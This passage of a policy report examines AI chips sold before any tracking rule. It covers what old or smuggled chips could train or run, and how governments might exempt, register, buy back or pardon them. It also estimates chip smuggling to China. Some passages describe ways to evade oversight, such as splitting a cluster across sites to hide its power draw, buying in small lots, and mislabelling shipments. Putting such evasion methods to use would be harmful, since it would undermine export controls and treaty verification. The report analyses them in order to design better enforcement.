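Some evidence suggests much faster progress. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. Some of this comes from cheaper hardware and price competition, and the figure covers inference, so it can't replace the training estimate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B gets results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. If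 it trained on 6 trillion tokens, its 32 billion parameters would imply about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, over 400 times fewer than Grok 4. A thousand H100s could do that in about five weeks. But similar scores on several benchmarks don't make two models equally good, and small models often learn partly from the outputs of larger ones.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs have also grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent range of four to six times. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest run at the end of 2026 would use about 5 × 10^27 operations.

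Suppose someone has 100,000 H100e at that point, adds no more chips, and trains one model for five months. The table shows what that run would be worth if methods improved threefold a year and the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year.

| End of year | Operations in the five-month run | Equivalent with 2026 methods | Operations in the largest run | Largest run compared with the cluster's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
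| 2026 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^27 | 10 times |
| 2027 | 5 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^28 | 50 times |
| 2028 | 5 × 10^26 | 4.5 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^29 | 250 times |

By the end of 2028, the cluster could train a model about as capable as the best of 2026. But the leading companies would have the same improved methods and be able to use 250 times as many operations, so the cluster would be much further behind them than when it started.

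Both results depend on trends that may change. If methods improved by a factor of only 1.8 a year, the cluster would need almost four years to match the largest run of 2026, while at a factor of 5.3 it would need less than a year and a half. The largest runs can't keep growing twice as fast as the world's stock of chips for long. Epoch AI expects the leading companies could use up most of their room to expand within a few years. If the largest runs grew by a factor of only 2.5 a year from the end of 2026, after two years they would be about 60 times the size of the cluster's, instead of 250 times.

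The cluster's owner would also have to know the new methods. Leading companies keep many of their methods secret, although employees change jobs and other researchers often rediscover the ideas. Gundlach and colleagues argued in late 2025 that much of the measured improvement appears only in large training runs. A cluster of 100,000 H100e is big enough to benefit, but a smuggler with 500 chips might gain much less than the average improvement.

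Better software can also make the same chips faster without changing the model. In MLPerf Training, a series of independent speed tests, AMD's results improved by about 20 per cent on unchanged hardware and Nvidia's by 20 to 85 per cent, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. The 40 per cent assumed above could therefore rise, up to a limit of 100 per cent.

### Strong models from restricted chips

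Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a sixth of the operations estimated for GPT-4, and it was generally the better model. Its weights were open, so anyone could download and run it. Some strong open models of 2026 were also trained on hardware that would count as old under a tracking mandate.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) ranked Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as the most capable open model in May 2026. Its series began in 2025 with Kimi K2, which Moonshot trained on H800s. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10^24 operations, slightly fewer than DeepSeek-V3's. Moonshot then trained a successor, K2.5, on about 15 trillion more tokens, which brought the total to roughly 6 × 10^24 operations. A cluster of 2,048 H800s, like DeepSeek's, could do all of this training in about three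 months. Nvidia could sell H800s to China only until October 2023, so the chips used to train Kimi K2 were probably well over a year old when the model came out.

These models are close in ability to the best closed ones, which only their developers can run or rent out. Open models had trailed by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The gap in hacking and related security work was six to seven months in October, when GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, led the open models on Epoch AI's index of those skills.

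The small training totals probably understate what it took to develop the models. They leave out experiments and most of the later training that teaches a model to reason and use tools. Developers of open models can also train on answers from closed models, which gives them some of the benefit of other companies' chips. If the leading companies stopped this practice, a group with only old chips might fall behind faster.

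Open models are also getting larger. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, compared with 671 billion for V3. But even a training run ten times the size of V3's would take 10,000 H100e only about three months.

100,000 H100e is also a realistic size for a government-backed cluster. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Hardwareluxx counts 550,000 Blackwell chips at Colossus 2, or about 1.4 million H100e, so Horinger would have nearly 100,000 H100e.

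### Joining scattered chips

No one could use all the untracked chips as a single computer. Hyperscalers own most of them and have their own uses for them. Smuggled chips usually arrive in small lots. Someone who wanted 100,000 H100s would have to gather 12,500 eight-chip servers, probably from hundreds of sellers, and an informant could notice any of those purchases.

The servers would then need a fast network. Chips in a training run constantly exchange results, and one slow connection can hold up all the others. Each H100 can send 450 gigabytes a second to the other seven in its server but only 50 gigabytes a second to other servers. Connecting the servers at that speed takes expensive switches and network cards, which a buyer would have to find separately if they didn't come with the chips. But DeepSeek's success with H800s, whose links inside the server are less than half as fast as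 the H100's, suggests that good engineers can work around a moderately slow network.

Memory is less of an obstacle in training. A common training method stores about 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 1 trillion parameters needs about 16 terabytes. Two hundred H100s have that much memory in total, and any cluster big enough to finish the run in a reasonable time would have far more.

A large site is hard to hide because it uses so much power. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts for about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 1.1 kilowatts each. An Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses needs 1.1 gigawatts for about 700,000 H100e, or 1.6 kilowatts each. At those rates, 100,000 H100e would draw 110 to 160 megawatts, about as much as 90,000 to 125,000 American homes. A power company would notice such a customer, and satellite images would probably show the cooling equipment. If the 100,000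 H100e were split evenly across ten sites, each site would draw only 11 to 16 megawatts and look much like an ordinary data centre.

Splitting a cluster across sites used to make training impractical, because in ordinary training groups of chips share their updates after every step. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, each update takes two bytes per parameter, and a step takes ten seconds. The sites would have to exchange 200 gigabytes after each step, which takes 160 seconds over a link of 10 gigabits a second. The chips would be idle about 94 per cent of the time.

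DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, avoids most of this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then the sites combine their changes and continue. In the main experiment, eight groups of chips exchanged updates only once every 500 steps and matched ordinary training. With the figures above, the sites would work for 5,000 seconds between exchanges and lose about 3 per cent of their time. A 2025 Google study of models with up to 10 billion parameters found that the method held up well as models grew.

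Other groups have tried similar methods over the ordinary internet. In late 2024 Prime Intellect, an American start-up, trained a model with 10 billion parameters across three continents, using 1 trillion tokens, or 6 × 10^22 operations. In March 2026 the Covenant-72B paper reported using volunteers' machines to train a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or 4.8 × 10^23 operations. That is about eight times the computation of the earlier run, but only a seventh of that used for DeepSeek-V3 and a thousandth of that used for Grok 4.

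These projects had to handle home-grown networks and participants who could leave at any time. A government with ten sites of its own and private fibre between them would have a much easier task. It could probably use DiLoCo or a similar method for a training run well above 10^24 operations, but nobody has publicly demonstrated a run at the scale of Grok 4 on scattered older chips.

Reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, is easier to split across sites. Most of the chips run the model to produce attempts and need updated parameters only occasionally. Prime Intellect trained a model with 32 billion parameters this way in 2025, using computers in many places. As more training moves to this stage, distance between sites will matter less, but the chips will have to be good at inference.

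### Running models on old chips

Someone with untracked chips may not need to train a model, because they can install another company's open model on their servers within hours. The H200 can still run the leading open models. SemiAnalysis publishes tests of the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.3 on both H200s and the newest Blackwell chips.

A model handles each request in two stages. First it reads the whole prompt at once, and the chip's arithmetic speed is usually the limit. Then it writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips have to fetch the model's parameters and a cache of notes on the conversation so far, so the limit is usually how fast the memory can deliver data. Memory size also matters, because the parameters and all the users' caches have to fit.

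Memory can limit how many conversations the older chips handle at once. According to Epoch AI, Kimi K2.6's parameters take 500 gigabytes at four bits each, and its cache takes about 35 kilobytes for each token of a conversation. An AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks using software tools, can easily build up a conversation of 262,000 tokens, which needs about 9 gigabytes of cache. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 140 gigabytes for caches, enough for about 15 such agents. A rack of 72 GB300s (Blackwell chips) has 20.7 terabytes, enough for about 2,200 agents. On memory alone, the new rack can hold about 30 agents per chip, compared with fewer than two in the old server.

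Joining two H100 servers would make room for many more agents, because the pair would need only one copy of the parameters. That would leave 780 gigabytes for caches, enough for about 85 agents, but the servers would have to exchange data over a network slower than their internal connections.

Epoch AI's index for running agents estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once (Li, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, 2026). Capacity on that index grew 4.6 times in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, November 2026). All the chips sold by mid-2025 therefore made up 38 per cent of the world's raw computing power a year later, but only 22 per cent of its capacity for agents.

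*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian summary of the finding that agent capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, gives a 90 per cent range of 4.2 to 5.1. A GB300 has eight times the agent capacity of an H200 but only about two and a half times the peak 8-bit speed. By mid-2026, Blackwells supplied about 73 per cent of agent capacity and Google's TPU v7 another 14 per cent. All Hopper, older TPU, Trainium, AMD and Huawei chips together supplied the remaining 13 per cent.

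The index estimates what the hardware should be able to do and doesn't account for weak software. When Epoch AI compared it with real results on the open model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput. If other chips fell short by a similar proportion, the comparison between them would still be valid.

The gap was even larger in a practical test by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI systems. It measured how many coding agents each chip could serve at an acceptable speed with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The GB300 served 57.5 and the H200 served 1.4, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. NVIDIA advertises the result as up to 20 times more agents per megawatt. But NVIDIA tuned the GB300 set-up itself, while Artificial Analysis built the one for the H200, so tuning may explain some of the difference.

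On those figures, 100,000 H200s could run 140,000 coding agents at once, and so could about 2,400 GB300s, or 34 racks. On the index's smaller ratio, it would still take only 12,500 GB300s. For this kind of work, an export controller who lets a few dozen new racks reach the wrong buyer could therefore do as much harm as one who loses track of tens of thousands of older chips.

Old chips will probably fall behind new ones more slowly from now on. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, which is less than the 4.6-fold growth of the total. The next step, from the GB300 to Nvidia's Vera Rubin, should multiply agent capacity per chip by about 2.2, whereas the previous step, from the H200, multiplied it by eight. This matters for a tracking mandate because most of the untracked computing power is already on newer chips such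 as Blackwells, which will fall behind much more slowly than H100s have.

Old chips also do better on short tasks than on long ones. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's Blackwells could generate 20 billion tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens but only 500 million for requests of 128,000. A government that wanted to translate intercepted messages or sort through social media posts would mostly make short requests, and it could use a smaller model that fits comfortably on an H100.

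### Fixed dangers and moving ones

The reason to worry about old chips is that some dangers stay the same as newer models improve. A model that can help an untrained person do something seriously harmful can still do so three years later, and someone with an old server needs only an open model with that ability. Old chips can also still train models. A cluster of 10,000 H100e could pass 10^25 operations in a month, so a treaty that banned training runs above that limit would already have to account for clusters of that size.

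Much of this danger would remain even if every AI chip were tracked. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a single gaming card trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures. Nobody proposes to track gaming cards, so anything a single copy of such a model can do will be widely available. Tracking helps only with work that takes many chips, such as training a new model in secret or running tens of thousands of agents.

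Other dangers depend on who has the more advanced AI. An army planning with a model from 2026 may be at a serious disadvantage against one with a model from 2028. In hacking, defenders with newer models can find and repair the weaknesses that an older model can exploit. A cluster that falls from a tenth to a 250th of the largest run soon loses most of its importance for these dangers, and the gap in running agents puts it further behind. Most arguments for export controls concern dangers that depend on who is ahead, so new chips deserve more attention than old ones in export policy.

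Hacking would be a good test of the two views. Each year, researchers could have the best open model of 2026 try to hack up-to-date software in a closed test network. If its success rate fell quickly, defenders would be keeping ahead, and old chips would matter less for this risk. If the rate stayed level for two or three years, every server that could run the model would remain a concern.

To estimate what the untracked chips could train, researchers need a better record of how many operations it takes to reach a fixed level of capability. If a developer matched Grok 4 across a wide range of unfamiliar tasks with 5 × 10^25 operations, that would show that 10,000 H100e could train a model that capable in about five months. The result would be more convincing if the developer had not trained on a stronger model's answers, because a secret project might not have access to them. A public training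 run of more than 10^25 operations on H100s at several distant sites would show that a hidden cluster doesn't have to be in one place.

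## Exempting, declaring or pardoning existing chips

Any government that tracks chips has to decide how to treat those sold before tracking began. It can exempt them, make owners declare them, reward owners who declare, pardon people who hold them illegally, or buy the chips. These options differ in how much the authorities would learn and in what an owner could gain by not declaring.

To compare these approaches, suppose a cloud provider in Thailand lawfully bought 1,000 H100s in 2024. It still runs 800 of them but quietly sold the other 200 to a broker, who shipped them to Shenzhen.

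### Exemption, permanent or until the next sale

Under a full exemption (permanent grandfathering), the Thai company has no duties and the authorities learn nothing about its 1,000 chips. The authorities would still need to know which chips were exempt, because makers often keep selling a model after a rule begins, and a smuggler could pass off a Blackwell sold in 2028 as one sold in 2026. Makers could give the authorities the serial numbers of every chip shipped before the rule began, which would take no effort from owners.

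A full exemption worked well enough for American medicines. The Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 requires makers to put a code with a unique serial number on each package of most prescription drugs. The Food and Drug Administration exempted uncoded packages that makers had packed before 27 November 2018. Most medicines expire within a few years, so the exempt packages soon left the market. AI chips have no expiry date. If they last nine years on average, most of those in use today will still be working in 2033.

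A narrower exemption ends when the owner sells or moves the chip. Huizenga's June amendment to the Chip Security Act would probably exempt chips already abroad in this way. The Thai company could run its 800 chips indefinitely, but it would need an audit or another approved check if it sold them to a firm in Bangkok or moved them to Vietnam. The authorities would then learn about the chips when they are most likely to be diverted.

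An owner could avoid this duty by leasing the chips instead of selling them, or by selling the company that owns them, so the rule would have to treat a change of control as a transfer. The rule would also make old chips slightly less attractive to lawful buyers, who would have to pay for the checks. Some owners would therefore keep their chips longer, and others would be tempted to sell them without reporting the sale. The 200 chips in Shenzhen would stay hidden, since nobody there is likely to report a resale to the US government.

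### Declaration, compulsory or rewarded

If declaration were compulsory, every owner above a certain size would have to report the models, serial numbers and locations of its chips, and keep the report up to date. The Thai company's supplier has records of 1,000 chips, so declaring 800 would invite questions about the other 200. The company would probably declare 1,000 and hope that nobody counted them.

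Inspectors would need to check only a small sample of the declared chips. If 20 per cent were missing and inspectors asked to see 14 chips, chosen at random by serial number, the chance that all 14 would be present is 0.8^14, or about 4 per cent. If only 1 per cent of a large declared stock were missing, they would need to check about 300 chips to have similar confidence of finding a missing one.

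The United States has already had a limited duty of this kind. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required cloud providers to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order showed that governments can run such a scheme, but notes that nobody tested whether the reports would be complete if companies had reason to cheat. A group with 10,000 H100s could have trained a very capable model without reporting anything.

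In November 2026 the Commerce Department set a much lower threshold for a different purpose. Its new rule covers data centres that give companies from China and certain other countries access to more computing power than about 750 H100s. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), operators that already serve such customers have 90 days from the rule's start to get a licence or risk restrictions on future chip exports. They would presumably have to describe their chips and customers in the application. The department is therefore willing to impose new duties on data centres that are already running, although an operator renting out 700 H100s could lawfully disclose nothing.

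Host countries can ask for more. The Vanguard USA also reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Officials could use each figure as a partial check on the other. If a site had imported 10,000 H100s but used only enough electricity for 6,000, its operator would have to explain whether the rest were switched off or gone.

Governments can also make declaration voluntary and reward it. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield suggests that only companies that accept oversight should be able to accumulate many of the newest chips. The November rule contains one small such reward. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The Commerce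 Department could ask them to report their older chips in those countries too.

Huizenga's amendment would allow a broader reward. It would have the department advise Congress on whether to loosen export controls for countries where chips carry a security mechanism. It would also let the department set different requirements for different regions and companies, so a buyer that declared its old chips might get lighter checks on its new ones. The amendment doesn't propose this exchange, and its operative sections contain no general duty to declare old chips and no amnesty. The final defence package could differ, but Eastland reported on 4 December that the bill had changed little.

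The weakness of a voluntary scheme is that companies can lawfully choose not to declare their chips. Our Thai company would weigh the value of easier imports against the risk that an inspector would notice the 200 missing chips. If it had stopped buying chips, it would have no reason to take part. The authorities couldn't treat its absence as a sign of guilt, because an honest company with no plans to expand might also stay out.

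### Buying chips back

In a buy-back, owners sell their chips to the government, which learns each chip's serial number and last holder. The chips also leave private hands, so nobody has to keep checking where they are. But the owner gives up whatever the chip would have earned. An H100 rented out for 70 per cent of the year at $2.35 an hour, a typical rate for one-year contracts in March 2026, brings in about $14,400 before costs. If the government offered $14,000, half the original price, the owner could collect that much in rent within a year and still have the chip.

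At the end of 2025, owners other than the five largest American companies held about 5.8 million H100e. Buying all of it at $14,000 per H100e would cost about $81 billion. The owners who accepted the offer would also tend to be those with the worst chips. A company could sell its faulty servers, keep its good ones, and look cooperative.

A cheaper scheme could focus on buying chips that are a nuisance to count. Buying a million A100s and A800s at, say, $5,000 each would cost $5 billion and remove less than 1 per cent of the world's computing power, but inspectors would have a million fewer chips to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests buying broken chips at a discount so that nobody can repair them and run them at a hidden site. It also suggests letting owners keep their chips if they house them in a monitored data centre,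 perhaps with subsidised electricity.

### Two plans for a first inventory

The two most detailed plans for counting existing chips come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that works on the risks of AI more capable than humans. Aaron Scher helped write both, so their agreement on many points is not independent evidence for those points. Both assume that governments have become far more worried about AI than they are now.

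*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, describes a process that begins with each country reporting which of its data centres contain AI chips. Each country would identify and count the chips and enter their owners and locations in a registry. International inspectors would then visit the declared sites and check that a random sample of the listed chips was there. If they feared that someone could remove chips between visits, they could install cameras and guard the exits. After that, every sale would require an update to the registry.

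The pair rate such a registry as highly feasible and think governments could set one up in under a year. They have little confidence in that estimate, which assumes political will comparable to America's after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also accept that the millions of chips already in use would make the start difficult. They would aim to find a significant fraction of these chips rather than all of them, relying on the small number of chipmakers, new laws and intelligence agencies.

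Small owners would be the hardest to track. Scher and Thiergart suggest tax breaks or other help for universities and start-ups that move their chips into large data centres. Governments could also offer researchers cheap access to public computers, so that fewer of them need their own chips.

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 is stricter. It covers any group of chips with more than 16 H100e of computing power or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Two standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building would stay outside the rule, but a third would bring all three under it. Seventeen 80-gigabyte A100s would also be covered because they exceed the memory limit, though they have the computing power of only about five H100s.

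Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. The draft sets the limit at 16 because that many H100s, running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations, the largest training run it would allow. But 100 owners with 16 H100s each could together reach that total in about a week if they could train efficiently over slow connections. The draft therefore forbids owners from splitting up larger clusters to avoid the rule, and it counts separate groups of chips as one cluster if they are networked to work together.

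Every larger cluster would have to be at a site declared to the treaty's monitoring body. Big data centres could usually stay where they were, under the same owners, if inspectors could monitor them. Clusters below 1,000 H100e would generally have to move to a larger site, where their owners could use them remotely. Each country would submit a register of chip types, quantities, locations, network connections and any available serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days.

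The authorities would bring the largest clusters under monitoring first.

| Size of cluster | Deadline for monitoring | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 H100e | Day 1 | 1.2 days at 10,000 H100e |
| Over 1,000 H100e | Day 10 | 12 days at 1,000 H100e |
| Over 100 H100e | Day 100 | 117 days at 100 H100e |
| Over 16 H100e | Year 2 | 2 years at 16 H100e |

The deadlines sensibly prioritize clusters by closely following the time each would need to break the limit. The two-year deadline comes from an appendix and conflicts with the treaty's main text, which allows 120 days for all covered clusters. The longer period seems more realistic because, according to the draft, clusters below 100 chips are likely to be quite hard to find. But a staged schedule gives a dishonest owner time to divide a large cluster before inspectors arrive.

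### Finding what owners leave out

Inspectors can fairly easily confirm that declared chips exist by checking a random sample, but sampling declared chips cannot reveal undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls the separate task of looking for omissions checking completeness, which means making sure that the declarations omit no large cluster and no large use of a declared cluster. It defines "large" as thousands of chips.

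Declarations by five companies would be a good start, because they owned 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is about 14.2 million of the 20 million H100e sold by then. If the other owners held an average of 1,000 H100e each, there would be 5,800 of them. The simplest way to check whether all owners had reported is to subtract the declared total from total sales. The table shows the result if the sales estimate could be wrong by 3 per cent, or 600,000 H100e, in either direction.

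| Share of estimated sales declared | Apparent gap (millions of H100e) | Possible undeclared amount (millions of H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 5.8 | 5.2 to 6.4 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| 97% | 0.6 | 0 to 1.2 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 0 to 0.8 |

Subtraction works while much of the stock is undeclared, but it becomes less useful as more owners comply. With 97 per cent declared, the hidden chips could total anywhere from zero to 1.2 million H100e. That range includes the 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had taken to China by then. The same percentage error on the larger September 2026 stock of about 40 million H100e would be 1.2 million in either direction.

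Three per cent is also optimistic for an outside estimate, since Epoch's count of Blackwells was 15 per cent below Nvidia's own figure. Scrapped chips add more uncertainty. If 1 per cent of the 20 million H100e had failed, that would account for a gap of 200,000 H100e, and a dishonest owner could claim that its missing chips were among the failures. The destruction certificates in MIRI's draft would prevent such false claims.

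A treaty might need far more accuracy than subtraction can provide. Scher and Thiergart argue that verification should make cheating many times harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take over 100 times as long. If the run would otherwise use 100,000 H100e, the hidden cluster would have to be smaller than 1,000 H100e, which is one part in 20,000 of all the computing power sold by the end of 2025.

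Inspectors would do better to match chips one by one by serial number than to compare totals. Suppose Nvidia's records list a million chips, and owners declare 960,000 of them and hold destruction certificates for another 15,000. The remaining 25,000 are unexplained, but inspectors would know to question each chip's last known buyer.

The matching would produce false alarms. Repair shops swap parts, clerks mistype numbers, and server makers may record the server but not every chip inside it. If 1 per cent of the records for 20 million chips were wrong, inspectors would have 200,000 mismatches to resolve. But honest mistakes should be spread across thousands of buyers, so a block of 2,000 missing chips from one reseller would stand out. A smuggler could avoid that pattern by buying in small lots, but would have to deal with many more sellers.

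Some trails would end before reaching the current holder because, as Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer, shell companies often ship the chips on and then disappear. The records would still show which chips were missing and who had sold them to the shell company, but not whether the chips were now in Shenzhen or in a warehouse in Johor.

Checking a declaration of existing stock can depend heavily on old records, as it did in South Africa. After the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and declared its nuclear material, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors checked whether any was missing. They used the enrichment plant's operating records to work out how much highly enriched uranium it could have produced. Even with the government's cooperation, they took about two years to conclude that this amount was consistent with the declaration. For AI chips, the equivalent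 records belong to chipmakers, server makers and resellers, and some resellers will close or lose their files before anyone asks for them. A government that might want an inventory later could order these companies to keep their records now, before it decides what to do about the chips.

### Confessing under present export rules

Someone who has broken American export rules can already tell BIS about it through a voluntary self-disclosure. If the agency didn't know about the breach, it normally treats the disclosure as a reason for a smaller penalty. In 2024 BIS added to its guidelines that deliberately not disclosing a significant breach could lead to a larger penalty.

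BIS can still fine a company that discloses a violation, and can refer the case to prosecutors. American rules also generally forbid anyone who knows that an item was illegally exported from using, selling or servicing it without BIS's permission. A company that confessed to holding 1,000 diverted H100s could therefore be unable to use them lawfully, even if it paid no fine.

The system helps an exporter that discovers a mistake in its own shipments. It does little to produce an inventory of existing chips, because an owner that has broken no rule has nothing to disclose. The Thai company could report the 200 chips it sold to the broker without giving BIS a list of the other 800.

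### The case for an amnesty

An amnesty would go further by protecting holders from punishment for earlier breaches if they declare their chips before a deadline. Holders would report the chips, their locations and, ideally, the seller. The seller's identity may be the most valuable information, since one seller can lead investigators to many other buyers.

A short amnesty could work for people on the edge of the illegal trade. Some resellers probably bought chips with doubtful paperwork and asked no questions. Some data centres may have found out only later that their supplier had lied about where the chips were going. An agency with few investigators would need years to punish each of them. An amnesty could get many of these holders to declare their chips at once, and anyone found with undeclared chips afterwards would have a much weaker excuse.

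The promise has to be legally sound. In January 1968 the US Supreme Court ruled that the government could not convict people for failing to register certain weapons if registering would have amounted to confessing a crime. Congress then barred prosecutors from using a registration against the owner for earlier offences. It also gave owners of machine guns and similar weapons a month, from 2 November, to register them without penalty, and they registered tens of thousands. Companies can't claim the constitutional protection against self-incrimination, but their managers can, and few would sign a declaration that prosecutors might use against them.

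The main objection to an amnesty is that it rewards smugglers while mostly attracting people who would have obeyed the law anyway. More generous terms would attract more smugglers, but only by letting them keep more of what they gained. As a rough example, suppose a broker in Singapore holds 1,000 diverted H100s worth $20 million. American law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of an unlawful deal, so being caught might cost $40 million plus the chips, or $60 million in all. If the amnesty cancels the fine but takes the chips, declaring costs $20 million and is worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is above one in three. If the broker can keep the chips at an inspected site for $1 million in costs, declaring is worthwhile once that chance exceeds about 1.7 per cent.

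Raising the chance of being caught avoids this trade-off. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would give informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the fines that BIS collects, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. For a $40 million fine, that would be $4 million to $12 million, enough to make the broker worry that any technician who had installed the servers might report the sale. Matching sales records with declarations would also make detection more likely. An amnesty would therefore work better after those records had been collected, when holders could expect an inspection.

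An amnesty could also exclude the people who least deserve it, such as anyone already under investigation or anyone who had organised shipments to China. It could cover only chips that their maker had shipped before the amnesty was announced, which the government could check by serial number. This cutoff would stop people from smuggling new chips in order to have them pardoned. But the cutoff would do less to deter buyers who expect a second amnesty, since someone who expects one in 2029 has less to fear from buying smuggled chips in 2027.

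Even a well-designed American amnesty would have little effect in China. A company in Shenzhen gains nothing from surrendering its H100s, and letting it keep them would defeat the purpose of the export controls. For export control, an amnesty is worth trying mainly on resellers and data centres in other countries, and it should be judged more by the suppliers it exposes than by the number of chips declared.

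Under a treaty that limited AI development, China would have to declare all its large clusters, including those with smuggled chips. It would be unlikely to do so if each entry could lead to an American prosecution. The register in MIRI's draft would list what the chips are and where they are, but not how their owners got them. The United States might also have to promise not to use the register in export-control cases, which would pardon some serious smuggling in exchange for knowing where the chips were.

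## What enforcement can do while most chips are untracked

Export controllers have to act before the untracked chips are inventoried. They are mainly concerned with a small part of that stock, the chips that smugglers have already taken to China or could still take there.

### Chips already smuggled to China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public estimate, puts the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's total. The estimate covers only chips that entered the country, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

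Epoch used two methods. The first was to add up alleged cases from indictments and press investigations, which gave a total of about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Nearly 90 per cent of that comes from two cases. The alleged $2.5 billion Supermicro diversion accounts for roughly 80,000 chips, and Bloomberg's reporting suggests that another 50,000 are missing from Megaspeed's data centres. The other cases range from about 10,000 chips down to six A100s in a case involving a college student.

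Epoch discounts these allegations, assuming that between half and all of the Supermicro servers and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. The middle of each range, plus the smaller cases, comes to about 190,000 H100e. Subtracting a fifth for inaccurate reports leaves about 150,000. Epoch then guesses that investigators and journalists have found a quarter of all smuggling, which would put the true total at about 600,000. Its full simulation gives a median of 530,000 for this method.

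Most of the uncertainty comes from the guess about what share of the smuggling investigators found. If they found only 10 per cent, the same calculation would give 1.5 million H100e, and if they found 80 per cent it would give 190,000. Epoch based its guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent), which may be poor guides to a trade only a few years old. The total would also fall by more than a quarter if Megaspeed diverted nothing, contrary to the allegation against it.

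The second method starts from the sellers in China. If 75 dealers each sold 1,600 smuggled chips a year, together they would sell 120,000. Epoch thinks about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such dealers, which would bring the yearly total to about 146,000. Its simulation uses wide ranges for these numbers and allows for larger sales in 2025. The median result is 700,000 H100e for the two years. The two methods give roughly similar results, but they aren't fully independent because they share some cases.

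The figures for dealers come from an earlier estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) puts the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch's figure for the same year is 169,000. Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though dealers may advertise chips they don't have, and Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and likely unreliable.

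American officials' estimate from July 2025 was much smaller and now looks too low. They estimated that about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. The Supermicro indictment alleges that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025 alone, which would be about 16,000 chips at the average price in that case.

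Trade data suggest that Malaysia is one of the main smuggling routes. Malaysian and Chinese records of the server trade between the two countries differ by $3.2 billion, which would pay for about 70,000 chips at $45,000 for each chip and its share of a server. Smuggling could explain the gap, because buying restricted chips is legal in China and importers there have less to hide than exporters in Malaysia, but the gap could also have innocent causes.

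Records of individual shipments are more specific but reveal far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, enough for perhaps 450 chips. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, through companies without the usual credentials. It counted only chips named in the records, so it missed any shipped under false labels, which smugglers often use. CNAS mentions chips disguised as tea or toys. A company that disclosed 32 H200 servers at a Shanghai data centre had received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia labelled "storage chassis", according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site*.

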